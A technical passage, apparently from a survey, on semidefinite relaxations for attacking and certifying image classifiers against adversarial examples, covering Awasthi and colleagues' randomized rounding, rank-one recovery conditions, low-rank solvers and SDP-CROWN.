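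The 2026 rules also changed what counts as a counterexample. Earlier competitions allowed small constraint violations, which in effect enlarged the perturbation budget. One tool could correctly certify an image while another received credit for an example just outside the budget. Ladner and colleagues now require the input to satisfy the original limits exactly, and they compute the network's output themselves. If the output misses the required condition by no more than 10⁻⁴, the tool still earns points, but its example can't overrule another tool's certificate. Attacks that use a mixed-integer solver need the same check, since solvers routinely accept tiny constraint violations.

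New hard instances have meanwhile appeared on larger networks. In 2022, the two networks with certified training had one hard instance among 20,000 test images. For the 2026 competition, Konstantin Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN on six newer networks with certified training, allowing 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet problems. It left 2,994 undecided, with rates from 1.3% to 14.3% depending on the network. The Challenging Certified Training benchmark consists of 60 problems sampled from the 60,000, including 18 of the undecided ones. In the competition, α,β-CROWN certified 27 of the 60, found counterexamples for 11, and left 22 undecided.

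## Semidefinite relaxations with random rounding

The triangle relaxation bounds each neuron separately, and branch and bound corrects the resulting errors by splitting neurons one at a time. A semidefinite relaxation models the products between unknowns in a single program. Its solution consists of vectors rather than pixel values, so the attacker needs a rule for turning the vectors into an image. Awasthi and colleagues use a randomized rule and, for quadratic classifiers, prove a limit on how much the resulting image can exceed the perturbation budget.

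### From numbers to vectors

Suppose we want to maximise

−(z₁z₂ + z₂z₃ + z₁z₃)

with each z between −1 and 1. Up to a constant and a factor, this is the maximum cut problem for a triangle. The objective is linear in each unknown when the other two stay fixed, so some optimal solution has every z equal to 1 or −1. At least two of the three then have the same sign, and the best possible value is 1.

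Lifting collects the products in a matrix X with entries Xᵢⱼ = zᵢzⱼ, which makes the objective linear in X. Every such matrix has no negative eigenvalues, diagonal entries of at most 1, and rank at most 1, meaning that all its rows are multiples of a single row. The rank condition isn't convex, because the average of two rank-one matrices usually has rank two. Dropping it leaves a convex set, and optimizing the objective over that set is a semidefinite program.

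A matrix without negative eigenvalues is a table of inner products, so we can write Xᵢⱼ = ⟨uᵢ, uⱼ⟩ for some vectors uᵢ. The relaxation in effect replaces each number zᵢ with a vector of length at most 1. The original problem is the special case in which all the vectors lie on one line. In a plane, three unit vectors can point 120 degrees apart, which makes each inner product −½ and the objective 1.5. This is the relaxation's optimum, and it overestimates the true maximum by 50%.

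*Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples* (2018), which applied the same idea to neural networks, credits the maximum cut relaxation to Goemans and Williamson (1995). Balda and colleagues encountered a problem related to maximum cut when they attacked networks that output images or other numerical values instead of labels, but they used a greedy algorithm rather than a semidefinite program.

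### The program for a quadratic classifier

A quadratic classifier decides between two classes by the sign of a polynomial of degree two. Around the original image, its attack objective has the form

g(x⁰ + z) = Σ Aᵢⱼzᵢzⱼ + Σ bᵢzᵢ + c,

where z is the perturbation and c = g(x⁰) is negative. The linear terms need one more vector, u₀, which has length 1 and stands for the number 1. The product zᵢzⱼ becomes ⟨uᵢ, uⱼ⟩, and zᵢ alone becomes ⟨uᵢ, u₀⟩. For an ℓ∞ budget of ε, the program is:

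maximise Σ Aᵢⱼ⟨uᵢ, uⱼ⟩ + Σ bᵢ⟨uᵢ, u₀⟩ + c
subject to ‖uᵢ‖ ≤ ε for every pixel, and ‖u₀‖ = 1.

Any real perturbation within the budget corresponds to the vectors uᵢ = zᵢu₀, which have the same objective value. The program's optimum is therefore an upper bound on g, and a negative optimum certifies the image. The program leaves out the pixel box, so the bound also covers some perturbed images with invalid pixel values.

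To get an image from the vectors, Awasthi and colleagues split each uᵢ into a part along u₀ and a part uᵢ⊥ at right angles to it. They then draw a vector ζ of independent standard Gaussian numbers and set

ẑᵢ = ⟨uᵢ, u₀⟩ + ⟨uᵢ⊥, ζ⟩.

Only the second term is random. It uses the same ζ for every pixel, so pixels whose vectors point in similar directions tend to change together. The attacker draws ζ several times and keeps the best result.

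The triangle problem has no linear terms, so the whole solution is random. The score of a draw is ¾‖ζ‖², which averages 1.5, the relaxation's optimum. About half of the draws reach the true maximum of 1. A draw that scores exactly 1 has a largest entry between 1 and 1.155, so it may exceed the budget by up to 15%.

### The theorem and its proof

For an image with n pixels, the theorem says that the algorithm does at least one of two things with probability as close to 1 as desired:

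- it finds an adversarial example within C·ε·√(log n) of the original, where C is a constant;
- it certifies that no adversarial example exists within ε.

The running time is polynomial in n. The proof has four steps.

1. **The average score is right.** The random parts satisfy E[ẑᵢẑⱼ] = ⟨uᵢ, uⱼ⟩, and the average of ẑᵢ is ⟨uᵢ, u₀⟩. Since g contains only products of two unknowns, single unknowns and a constant, the average of g(x⁰ + ẑ) equals the program's optimum. This is at least the true maximum of g within ε.
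2. **No pixel changes too much.** Each ẑᵢ is a fixed number of size at most ε plus a Gaussian with standard deviation at most ε. Gaussians rarely stray far from their mean, and even the largest of n such changes is very likely to be at most a constant times ε·√(log n).
3. **Good draws are common.** A high average alone could come from a few enormous scores. A theorem about low-degree polynomials of Gaussian variables rules this out, and gives a fixed positive probability that a draw scores at least the average.
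4. **Repetition makes success likely.** The chance that every draw fails shrinks exponentially with the number of draws.

The factor √(log n) grows slowly, but it matters at the budgets that evaluators use. If all 784 pixels of an MNIST image changed independently and randomly with standard deviation ε, the largest change would typically be about 3.3ε. At ε = 0.3, this is about the whole range from black to white, so we would learn almost nothing about the classifier from the theorem's first outcome. At ε = 0.01, the largest change would be about 0.033, which is still small.

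For a linear classifier, no such factor is necessary, because the FGSM step already gives the exact maximum.

### Why the algorithm gives up budget instead of score

Approximation algorithms usually satisfy the constraints but may reach only a fraction of the maximum score, such as half. This doesn't suit an attack, which has to get g above zero. Suppose the correct class leads by 1 and the best perturbation within the budget adds 1.2, raising g to 0.2. A method that guarantees half of the possible gain may add only 0.6 and leave g at −0.4. Its failure wouldn't show whether an adversarial example exists. Since the lead can be any number, no fixed fraction of the gain is always enough.

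An algorithm can avoid this problem by using a larger perturbation budget to match the best score achievable within ε. If it then fails to find an adversarial example, none exists within ε, so the image is certified at that budget. The larger budget is what allows the algorithm to run in polynomial time.

Awasthi and colleagues also use this guarantee for training. They search for a quadratic classifier by solving a convex program with a constraint for every allowed perturbation of every training image, and use the attack to find violated constraints. If some quadratic classifier is perfectly robust at ε, the method learns one with low error at a perturbation budget smaller by a factor of order √(log n).

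### Can the factor be smaller?

If a polynomial contains only products of two different unknowns, scaling a perturbation by r multiplies its score by r². An algorithm that exceeds the budget by a factor γ can therefore scale its answer back into the budget and keep at least 1/γ² of the best score. Awasthi and colleagues note that approximating the budget and approximating the score are equivalent, up to constants. Improving the √(log n) factor in the budget would therefore improve the log n factor in the score for the well-studied problem of maximising such a polynomial when each unknown is 1 or −1.

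Researchers have not reduced the bound on the relaxation's error below order log n. *Symmetric Grothendieck inequality* (2020) describes how an early bound of 2 log 2n was lowered to 2 log n for n above 60, which improves only the constant term. *Computing the Grothendieck constant of some graph classes* (2011) explains that the relaxation overestimates the maximum of some polynomials by a factor of order log n. Better rounding cannot remove this gap, because it is between the relaxation's optimum and the true maximum.

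Another algorithm might do better, but there is a limit here too. According to *Grothendieck-type inequalities in combinatorial optimization* (2011), no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a factor of (log n)^γ for any γ below 1/6, unless deterministic algorithms can solve every problem in NP in quasi-polynomial time (2 to the power of a polynomial in log n). In terms of the budget, the exponent 1/6 becomes 1/12, so the best possible factor could lie anywhere between roughly (log n)^(1/12) and (log n)^(1/2).

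This result doesn't rely on the exponential time hypothesis, the stronger assumption that 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem, needs exponential time. According to UA.News' *OpenAI presents three claimed scientific results*, OpenAI has published a subexponential algorithm for 3-SAT, with a proof in the proof-checking language Lean. A subexponential running time can be much longer than quasi-polynomial time, so the algorithm doesn't contradict the assumption used here.

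### Two-layer ReLU networks

A ReLU network isn't a polynomial, but with one hidden layer it comes close. Let aₖ be the weight of hidden neuron k in f_j − f_y, and let tₖ = wₖ · (x⁰ + z) be the neuron's input. Because ReLU(t) is half of t + |t|,

f_j − f_y = ½ Σ aₖtₖ + ½ Σ aₖ|tₖ|.

The linear sum and the neurons with negative weights cause no difficulty. For these neurons, −|tₖ| is concave, so a convex program can represent |tₖ| by a variable rₖ that must be at least tₖ and at least −tₖ.

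The neurons with positive weights are the source of the non-convexity. For each of them, Awasthi and colleagues write |tₖ| as the maximum of yₖtₖ over all yₖ between −1 and 1. The attack then has to choose the perturbation z and the numbers yₖ together:

maximise ½ Σ aₖtₖ + ½ Σ₊ aₖyₖtₖ − ½ Σ₋ |aₖ| |tₖ|
subject to |zᵢ| ≤ ε and |yₖ| ≤ 1.

Here Σ₊ runs over the neurons with positive weights and Σ₋ over those with negative weights. The middle sum is bilinear, meaning it is linear in each of y and z when the other is fixed.

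As before, lifting turns each zᵢ into a vector uᵢ of length at most ε and each yₖ into a vector vₖ of length at most 1. The program replaces yₖzᵢ with ⟨vₖ, uᵢ⟩ and any unknown that stands alone with the inner product of its vector and u₀. The program's optimum is again an upper bound, so a negative value is a certificate for this class.

Rounding needs a change, because the two kinds of unknowns have different roles. The attacker can accept a perturbation that somewhat exceeds the budget, but the argument needs every yₖ to stay between −1 and 1. If it does, the real network's score at the perturbed image is at least the bilinear score, since the network in effect uses the best possible yₖ. The rounding therefore shrinks the random part of y and enlarges the random part of z by the same factor λ, a number below 1:

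ẑᵢ = ⟨uᵢ, u₀⟩ + (1/λ)⟨uᵢ⊥, ζ⟩,
ŷₖ = ⟨vₖ, u₀⟩ + λ⟨vₖ⊥, ζ⟩.

The two factors cancel in every product ŷₖẑᵢ, so its average is still ⟨vₖ, uᵢ⟩. With m positive-weight neurons, λ is of order 1/√(log m).

Despite this, the theorem for quadratic classifiers doesn't carry over, partly because of the neurons with negative weights. The program computes their inputs from the fixed parts ⟨uᵢ, u₀⟩ alone, but the actual image also contains the random parts. Random variation raises the average of |tₖ|, which lowers the average score below the program's optimum, and dividing by λ makes this worse. Awasthi and colleagues can prove a guarantee if the program's solution satisfies certain regularity conditions. They consider this unsatisfactory because the conditions concern the solution for one image, not a recognisable property of the network, and they leave open whether a guarantee can be based on such a property.

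### The two-neuron network again

For the network g(x) = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − c, with the original at (0, 0) and an ℓ∞ budget of 1, we can solve the program by hand. Both neurons have positive weights. The best vₖ points in the same direction as the vector it multiplies, so the relaxed ReLU sum is

⟨u₁, u₀⟩ + ½‖u₁ + u₂‖ + ½‖u₁ − u₂‖.

The first term reaches its maximum of 1 when u₁ = u₀. Since the vectors have length 1, the squares of the two norms add up to 4, so the sum of the norms is largest, at 2√2, when u₁ and u₂ are at right angles. Both conditions can hold together, so the optimum is 1 + √2, or about 2.414. The true maximum is 2, and the triangle relaxation gives 3.

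With c = 2.5, the semidefinite program gives g ≤ −0.086, which certifies the image that the triangle relaxation left undecided. With c = 2.2, the program gives g ≤ 0.214, so the image remains undecided without branching.

Since u₁ = u₀ has no random part, rounding always sets x₁ = 1. The vector u₂ has no fixed part, so x₂ is purely random. The real ReLU sum is then 1 + max(1, |x₂|). Every draw with x₂ between −1 and 1 gives exactly 2, the highest score possible within the budget. Higher scores require |x₂| > 1, which is outside the budget, and matching the relaxation's optimum of 2.414 requires |x₂| to be at least √2.

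Randomness is more useful in the other small example, g(x) = ReLU(2x₁ − 2x₂) + ReLU(3x₂) − 3.5, where linear programming returned the harmless input (1, 1). The semidefinite optimum for the ReLU sum is about 4.098, compared with a true maximum of 4 and a triangle bound of 5. Rounding gives

x₁ = 0.866 + 0.5t and x₂ = −t,

where t is Gaussian. The fixed part alone, (0.866, 0), isn't an adversarial example. But if we clip each coordinate to the budget, every draw with t above 0.75 is one. With λ = 1, this happens in 23% of draws, so 20 draws almost always include a success.

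The semidefinite program isn't tighter than the triangle relaxation for every neuron. For example, the neuron ReLU(x − 5) is always off when x is between −1 and 1. Interval bounds show this, so the triangle relaxation gives an upper bound of exactly 0 on the neuron's output. The semidefinite program doesn't use these bounds and gives 0.05.

The program in *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples* (2018) is much looser here. It uses only the network's weights to bound how fast the score can change anywhere, and would let this neuron add 1. But it has to be solved only once for each pair of classes, and the solution applies to every image. Awasthi and colleagues expected their program to give better certificates because it takes the image into account, but in their experiments they counted only adversarial examples, not certificates.

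### The MNIST experiment

Awasthi and colleagues tested the attack on a network with 784 inputs, 1,024 hidden neurons and ten outputs. They trained it adversarially with PGD at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3. It classified 82.32% of the test images correctly, and 31.7% under a PGD attack. They then ran the semidefinite attack separately on images that PGD had broken and images that it had not:

| Budget | Images | Number tested | Broken by the semidefinite attack |
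|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | PGD succeeded, random sample | 300 | 297 |
| 0.3 | PGD failed, random sample | 800 | 244 |
| 0.01 | PGD succeeded, all such images | 138 | 138 |
| 0.01 | PGD failed, smallest gap between the top two scores | 100 | 45 |

At a budget of 0.3, the attack found adversarial examples for 30.5% of the sampled images on which PGD had failed. If that rate holds for all such images, running both attacks lowers the network's robust accuracy from 31.7% to about 22%. The result at 0.01 can't be extrapolated in the same way, because the 100 images were the ones that should be easiest to attack. The successful perturbations often looked sparser than PGD's.

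Each program has 1,809 vectors, one for each pixel and hidden neuron plus u₀, and its matrix has over 1.6 million distinct entries. Solving one program took 200 seconds on average on a four-core desktop computer. Awasthi, Dutta and Vijayaraghavan give three to four minutes per image in the notes to their public code. Trying all nine wrong classes for 10,000 test images would take about 5,000 hours, or seven months. They therefore tested samples of the images and targeted only one class per image, the one with the second-highest score. Another class can have a closer boundary, as in the DeepFool example, so the figures probably understate what the full attack could do.

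They also solved the program for a smaller budget than the one they were testing, so that the rounded perturbations would fit. They multiplied the 0.3 budget by 0.07, giving 0.021, and the 0.01 budget by 0.2, giving 0.002. A negative optimum would therefore certify only the smaller budget. In the first case, the fixed part of each pixel's change can't exceed 0.021, so the rest of any larger change has to come from the random part.

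### What the published code does

For each image, the script *full_sdp_attack_pgdfail.py* tries 22 values of λ from 0.00001 to 0.4, with up to 100 Gaussian draws for each. It clips every candidate to the budget and the pixel box, runs it through the real network, and stops at the first candidate that the network assigns to any wrong class. Every success is therefore a genuine adversarial example, whatever the relaxation's optimum. With the smallest values of λ, the random part is so large that clipping leaves almost every pixel changed by the maximum allowed. In that case, the attack is effectively choosing a random sign for each pixel's change, and the semidefinite solution determines which pixels tend to share a sign.

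The script also departs from the paper's formula. It takes the wrong slice of a matrix when computing the fixed part ⟨uᵢ, u₀⟩ and gets zero. The candidate instead contains ⟨uᵢ, u₀⟩ multiplied by a random number and divided by λ, so this part of the perturbation has the wrong sign in half of the draws.

This may even make the attack stronger. In the first two-neuron example, solving the program at 0.07 of the budget gives x₁ = 0.07 under the paper's formula, and after clipping, the ReLU sum can't exceed 1.07. The script's version pushes x₁ to 1 or −1 when λ is small and reaches the maximum of 2 in about half of the draws. If the published results came from this script, they come from a somewhat different rounding than the one in the paper. Anyone repeating the experiment should test both versions.

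### How strong was the PGD baseline?

The result at 0.3 depends on which images PGD missed, and the paper doesn't give the number of PGD steps or restarts. The public code builds on the MNIST challenge from Aleksander Madry's laboratory. That challenge's configuration file has settings for the number of steps, the step size and a random start, but not for restarts. This suggests that Awasthi and colleagues ran PGD once per image, while the semidefinite attack could test 2,200 candidates.

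*MNIST challenge* (Madry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) shows how much restarts can matter. Also at a budget of 0.3, one 100-step PGD run reduced the accuracy of a convolutional network to 92.52%, 50 restarts reduced it to 89.62%, and the best attack submitted by 2022 reduced it to 88.00%. So 50 restarts broke about 3% of the images that had survived a single run, and the best attack broke about 5%. If the two-layer network behaved the same way, a lack of restarts would explain only a small part of the 30.5%. But the two-layer network was far less robust, and PGD may well have missed more images that were easy to break from another starting point.

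A fair comparison would give PGD the same 200 seconds per image, enough for thousands of restarts on a network this small. A second test would replace the semidefinite solution with unstructured random vectors, keeping the same clipping and number of draws, to show how many successes come from solving the semidefinite program. One reviewer of the paper by Awasthi and colleagues also asked for a comparison with exact solvers, which are slow too but usually find more adversarial examples than PGD. Without these tests, the experiment shows that the semidefinite attack finds many adversarial examples that one PGD baseline missed, but not that it beats a well-run gradient attack.

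### Later semidefinite methods

The MNIST experiment seems to have no published replication, and later semidefinite work has mostly aimed at certificates. The same reviewer had suggested saving memory and time with the Burer–Monteiro method, which stores the large matrix as a product of two thin ones but makes the problem non-convex. *Tight Certification of Adversarially Trained Neural Networks via Nonconvex Low-Rank Semidefinite Relaxations* (2022) applied this low-rank approach to certification. It still describes PGD as the standard method for finding adversarial examples.

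Tightness has been the other difficulty. *On the Tightness of Semidefinite Relaxations for Certifying Robustness to Adversarial Examples* (2020) reports that the usual semidefinite relaxation of the attack problem is often loose in practice, although a related problem has exact solutions under certain conditions. More recent methods try to keep the accuracy of semidefinite programs with less computation. *SDP-CROWN* (2025) adds that accuracy to the fast bound propagation used in GPU verifiers, and *Fast SDP certification of neural networks* (2026) targets large datasets with many classes.

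Changing the norm and the activation function can make the problem much easier. *Adversarial Training of Two-Layer Polynomial and ReLU Activation Networks via Convex Optimization* (2024) considers networks with polynomial activations and ℓ2 budgets. It expresses the worst-case score around every training image within one semidefinite program, which a solver can optimise globally in polynomial time. An ℓ2 budget places a single quadratic constraint on the whole perturbation, while an ℓ∞ budget places one on every pixel. However, the method trains a robust network instead of generating attacks on an existing one.

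## When a relaxation's solution is itself an adversarial example

A semidefinite program needs random rounding when its solution vectors point in different directions. If they all lie along u₀, the vector that represents the number 1, each is a number times u₀, and rounding has no random part. These numbers form an actual image, which in the minimum-distance problem is provably the closest adversarial example. This can happen when a network has one hidden layer but is rare with more.

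### ReLU as three quadratic conditions

Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples*, introduced an encoding that works for any number of layers. A neuron with input t has output v = ReLU(t) exactly when

v ≥ 0, v ≥ t and v(v − t) ≤ 0.

The first two conditions make v and v − t non-negative, so their product can't be negative. The third then forces the product to be zero, so v equals the larger of 0 and t. Raghunathan and colleagues write the third condition as an equality. The inequality comes from Richard Zhang's *On the Tightness of Semidefinite Relaxations for Certifying Robustness to Adversarial Examples* and has the same solutions.

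Lifting replaces t with a vector p and v with a vector q. Call a vector's inner product with u₀ its height, since this is the number that an attacker reads off. The conditions become

⟨q, u₀⟩ ≥ 0, ⟨q, u₀⟩ ≥ ⟨p, u₀⟩ and ‖q‖² ≤ ⟨q, p⟩.

The last condition places q in a ball whose diameter runs from the origin to p. The other two conditions cut this ball with a plane, leaving a spherical cap. If p lies along u₀, the cap shrinks to the correct ReLU output, a single point. If p tilts away from u₀, the cap has some volume, and its highest point has height (⟨p, u₀⟩ + ‖p‖)/2, which is more than the correct output.

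Longer vectors at the same height tilt further, so constraints that keep vectors short tighten the relaxation. Raghunathan and colleagues add such a constraint wherever they know that a value t lies between l and u, by lifting the inequality (t − l)(t − u) ≤ 0. For a single neuron, the triangle relaxation is still at least as tight. For example, if the input lies between −1 and 3, the triangle allows outputs up to 0.75 at t = 0, while the semidefinite program allows outputs up to 0.866. The semidefinite program can be tighter when several neurons share inputs. Raghunathan and colleagues illustrate this with the neurons ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and ReLU(x₁ − x₂) from the two-neuron network. For an ℓ∞ budget of 1, their encoding bounds the sum of the two outputs by 1 + √2, the same value as the program of Awasthi and colleagues.

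### Recovering the closest adversarial example

For a wrong class j, the minimum-distance attack minimises ‖x − x⁰‖² subject to f_j(x) ≥ f_y(x). The relaxation gives each pixel a vector uᵢ and minimises the sum of ‖uᵢ − x⁰ᵢu₀‖² over all pixels. The neuron vectors must satisfy the three lifted conditions, and the heights in the last layer must give class j a score at least as high as that of class y.

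The inner products of all these vectors form a matrix G. If G has rank one, every vector lies along u₀, and the first column of G contains the number 1, the pixel values and the neuron outputs. The proof that these pixels are the best possible attack has two steps:

1. Because the program is a relaxation, its minimum can't exceed the true minimum.
2. If G has rank one, the lifted conditions turn back into the original ReLU conditions. The pixels then form a real image that meets the score constraint, and its squared distance from x⁰ equals the relaxation's minimum.

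No image that meets the constraint can be closer. Solving the program for each wrong class and keeping the shortest perturbation gives the closest adversarial example overall.

For the two-neuron network, the relaxation's solution gives an adversarial example. With c = 1 and the original at (0, 0), let R be the square root of ‖u₁‖² + ‖u₂‖², the distance the relaxation minimises. The relaxed ReLU sum can't exceed 2R, and it reaches 2R only if u₁ = R·u₀ and u₂ = 0. The sum has to be at least 1, so the minimum is R = 0.5, and the first column of G is (1, 0.5, 0, 0.5, 0.5). The attack is (0.5, 0), the same closest point the region-by-region search found by solving four programs. The same relaxation was inexact when the task was to maximise g within an ℓ∞ budget, so whether it recovers an attack depends on the norm and the form of the problem as well as the network.

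The solution must also be unique. Suppose an image has one pixel, with original value 0, and g(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) − 1 = |x| − 1. The closest points on the boundary are 1 and −1, and the relaxation gives the correct distance of 1. But the average of the two rank-one solutions is also a solution. It has rank above one, and its first column gives x = 0, the original image. Interior-point solvers, the standard type for semidefinite programs, converge to a solution of the highest possible rank, so they return neither attack. Richard Zhang therefore calls a relaxation tight only if it has a unique solution and that solution has rank one, which is stricter than requiring the correct optimal value.

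Even if the rank is higher, the network may misclassify the image in the first column. The ratio of the image's distance to the relaxation's minimum distance is then an upper bound on how far the attack is from optimal. For example, if these distances are 1.1 and 1.0, the image is at most 10% farther from the original than the closest adversarial example for that class.

### The one-neuron case

To find out when rank-one solutions occur, Richard Zhang studied a modified attack. It requires the outputs of the last hidden layer to lie within a distance ρ of a chosen target ẑ, instead of requiring a wrong label. The radius ρ applies to the hidden outputs and is unrelated to the perturbation budget.

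The hidden outputs that favour class j over class y fill a half-space. If the target ball lies inside this half-space and touches its edge, any image whose hidden output is in the ball is a successful attack. As ρ grows, the ball fills more of the half-space, and the modified problem approaches the original one. A rank-one solution proves that no closer image has a hidden output in the ball. But for a finite ρ, the modified problem is a restriction of the original, so there may be a closer adversarial example whose hidden output is outside the ball.

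With one neuron and one pixel, the problem is to minimise |x − x⁰| subject to |ReLU(x) − ẑ| ≤ ρ. The theorem says that the relaxation has a unique rank-one solution if and only if

ρ ≥ |ẑ| or ρ < ẑ/(1 − min(0, x⁰/ẑ)).

For ẑ = 1 and x⁰ = −3, the relaxation therefore fails when ρ is at least 0.25 but below 1:

| ρ | Closest valid input | True distance | Relaxation's distance | Input returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
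| 0.2 | 0.8 | 3.8 | 3.8 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 3.354 | 0 |
| 1 | −3 | 0 | 0 | −3 |

In the middle row, the relaxation returns x = 0 and predicts an output of 0.6. The real output at that point is 0, which is outside the target range of 0.5 to 1.5.

The failure comes from the shape of the region formed by the vectors p that allow an output close enough to the target. The region's lower edge is a hyperbola, with its tip on the axis along u₀ at height ẑ − ρ and its sides curving down towards x⁰. If x⁰ is close to the tip, the tip is the nearest point in the region, and the solution has rank one. If x⁰ is farther away, a point on the side is nearer than the tip. With ρ = 0.5, this point has height 0 and lies 1.5 to the side of the axis, at a distance of √(3² + 1.5²) = 3.354 from x⁰.

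Richard Zhang gives two sufficient conditions for a whole hidden layer. The first is that the original image already reaches the target ball, so it needs no perturbation. The second is that every target output is positive, ρ is small compared with the smallest target output, the weight matrix is well conditioned, and the original image's neuron inputs are not too far from the target.

This second condition is very restrictive. It fails if any neuron is off at the target, because that neuron's target output is 0. It also uses the inverse of WWᵀ, where W is the weight matrix, and this inverse exists only if the layer has no more neurons than inputs.

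### Why a second layer breaks it

Applying ReLU twice gives the same result as applying it once, so networks that compute ReLU(x) and ReLU(ReLU(x)) have the same attacks, but their relaxations differ. The one-layer relaxation requires the output vector q to lie in a ball around the target, while the two-layer relaxation only requires the first layer's output to lie in the hyperbola-shaped region, because the second layer has its own cap.

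The ball has a single point nearest the origin, and it lies on the axis. The hyperbola also contains points off the axis at a similar distance from the origin, and moving to one of them brings the relaxed solution closer to x⁰. For x⁰ = −3, ẑ = 1 and ρ = 0.2, the relaxation with one layer gives the correct distance of 3.8. Adding the redundant second ReLU lowers this value to 2.79, and the relaxation then returns the input −1.98, for which the real output is 0.

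### Tests on trained networks

Richard Zhang tested the modified problem on two MNIST classifiers. One had three fully connected layers of 50 neurons and used images shrunk to 7 by 7 pixels. The other used full-size images and had two convolutional layers followed by a fully connected layer of 100 neurons. He varied how many layers of each network he included, starting with the first layer alone, and ran 1,000 instances for each setting. The goal in each instance was to find the smallest change to one image that made its hidden outputs resemble those of another image.

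A solution counted as rank one if the largest eigenvalue of G was more than 1,000 times the second largest. With one convolutional layer, the success rate reached 100%, although the solver did less well at very small and very large radii, partly for numerical reasons. With two or more layers, the rate was 0%. These rates measure how often the relaxation recovered an exact solution to the modified problem, not how often the label changed. Both networks have more neurons in the first layer than inputs, so the theorem's second condition can't explain the successes with one layer, and the relaxation evidently works more often than the theorem guarantees.

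The fully connected instances took 5 to 20 minutes each with a general-purpose solver on a four-core processor. The convolutional ones were too large for that solver and took 15 to 60 minutes each with a custom method. Running 1,000 convolutional instances one after another would take between 10 and 42 days at that speed.

The custom method is a form of the non-convex Burer–Monteiro method that gives every unknown a vector with only two coordinates, one along u₀ and one perpendicular to it. If the solver reaches a local optimum where all the pixel vectors lie along u₀, the solution has rank one and is also globally optimal. If it stops elsewhere, it restarts from a new random point, up to five times. A failure therefore doesn't prove that the relaxation has no rank-one solution.

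### Working attacks from a loose relaxation

The relaxation can still produce successful attacks when it is loose. Richard Zhang applied the modified problem to actual misclassification on a small network with one hidden layer of 50 neurons, placing the target ball inside the half-space that favours the wrong class. The results depended on the radius:

| Radius ρ | Relaxation | Returned image |
|---|---|---|
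| Below 0.07 | No solution | None |
| 0.07 to 0.4 | Tight | Reaches the ball and changes the label |
| 0.4 to 60 | Loose | Misses the ball but still changes the label |
| Above 60 | Tight | Reaches the ball and changes the label |

Where the relaxation was loose, the returned image fell outside the ball but stayed inside the half-space containing it. The image was also closer to the original than the relaxation's objective value implied, because the objective includes the orthogonal components of the pixel vectors, which the image omits. An attacker can therefore solve the program for several radii and keep the closest image that the real network misclassifies.

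The paper doesn't report how many images this test covered, so its results don't give a success rate. They do show that the rank of G is a poor indicator of whether an attack succeeded. When the rank is high, the proof of optimality no longer holds, but the network may still mislabel the image, which only a forward pass can confirm.

### Low-rank solvers for adversarially trained networks

Hong-Ming Chiu and Richard Zhang later gave each unknown's vector r coordinates instead of two. Their method, from *Tight Certification of Adversarially Trained Neural Networks via Nonconvex Low-Rank Semidefinite Relaxations*, computes certificates rather than attacks. Setting r to 1 gives the original attack problem, and setting it to one more than the number of pixels and hidden neurons gives the full semidefinite program. Values in between give a relaxation that is at least as tight as the full program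 and has far fewer variables, but is non-convex.

All of these versions have the same convex dual, and any valid multipliers in the dual give an upper bound on g. A certificate therefore doesn't depend on solving the non-convex problem perfectly. The method works as follows:

1. Run PGD, and use its image and neuron outputs as the starting point, with small random sideways parts.
2. Find a local optimum with a standard non-linear solver, which also returns multipliers.
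3. Build a matrix from the multipliers and compute its smallest eigenvalue. If this is zero or above, up to a small tolerance, the solution is globally optimal and the bound is as good as the full program's.
4. Otherwise, add one coordinate to every vector, use the eigenvector as a direction of improvement, and return to step 2.

Chiu and Zhang rarely needed many coordinates: ten were enough in their experience. They tested the method on the networks with two hidden layers that Salman and colleagues had used for the convex relaxation barrier, but with ℓ2 budgets. The table gives the number of MNIST images out of 1,000 that survived PGD and the number that each method certified. The low-rank results use the version with bounds on every neuron's input:

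| Training | ℓ2 budget | Survived PGD | Low-rank method | α,β-CROWN | Best layer-wise linear program |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial (PGD) | 1.0 | 774 | 762 | 672 | 209 |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 1.5 | 471 | 411 | 248 | 11 |
| Standard | 0.3 | 916 | 911 | 797 | 728 |
| Standard | 0.7 | 485 | 381 | 124 | 37 |

On the adversarially trained network at a budget of 1.0, only 12 images remained undecided, so no attack could lower PGD's robust accuracy by more than 1.2 percentage points. The method took 47 seconds per image on a laptop. It returned only bounds, so every adversarial example in the experiment came from PGD.

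Depth still weakens the relaxation. Without neuron bounds, the method became loose on a network with six hidden layers, and on one with nine it was looser than linear programming. The version with neuron bounds stayed tighter than linear programming on both networks.

### SDP-CROWN

*SDP-CROWN* (2025) tightens linear bound propagation for ℓ2 budgets without storing a large matrix. To bound the neurons, ordinary bound propagation encloses the ℓ2 ball in a box. With n inputs, the box's corners are √n times as far from the centre as the ball's surface. *SDP-CROWN* keeps the slopes of the linear bound but uses a semidefinite relaxation to compute a better constant, which adds only one parameter per layer.

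For example, suppose x₁ and x₂ lie in a disc of radius 1. Bound propagation gives

ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂) ≤ ½(x₁ + x₂) + 1,

which allows values up to 1.707 on the disc. The new method lowers the constant from 1 to 0.707, and the bound's maximum becomes 1.414, which is the true maximum.

The percentages below come from 200 images per network. BICCOS is the cutting-plane verifier of Zhou and colleagues:

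| Network | ℓ2 budget | Survived PGD | SDP-CROWN | BICCOS | Low-rank method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected (MNIST) | 1.0 | 54% | 32.5% | 38% | 53% |
| ConvLarge (MNIST) | 0.3 | 84% | 79.5% | 0% | too slow |
| ConvLarge (CIFAR-10) | 8/255 | 72.5% | 63.5% | 6% | too slow |

*SDP-CROWN* took 73 seconds per image on the CIFAR-10 network, which has about 65,000 neurons. On the small network, the low-rank method certified far more images than *SDP-CROWN* but took about 18 minutes per image, compared with 2.5 seconds. The comparison favours methods that suit smooth classifiers, because the researchers retrained all the networks to limit how fast their scores can change.

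*SDP-CROWN* also returns bounds rather than inputs, and its figures for images that survive attack come from PGD. As with Wong and Kolter's dual, an attacker could take the final linear function, with coefficients w, and try the image x⁰ + ε·w/‖w‖₂. The paper doesn't test such images.

### Provably optimal attacks on smooth networks

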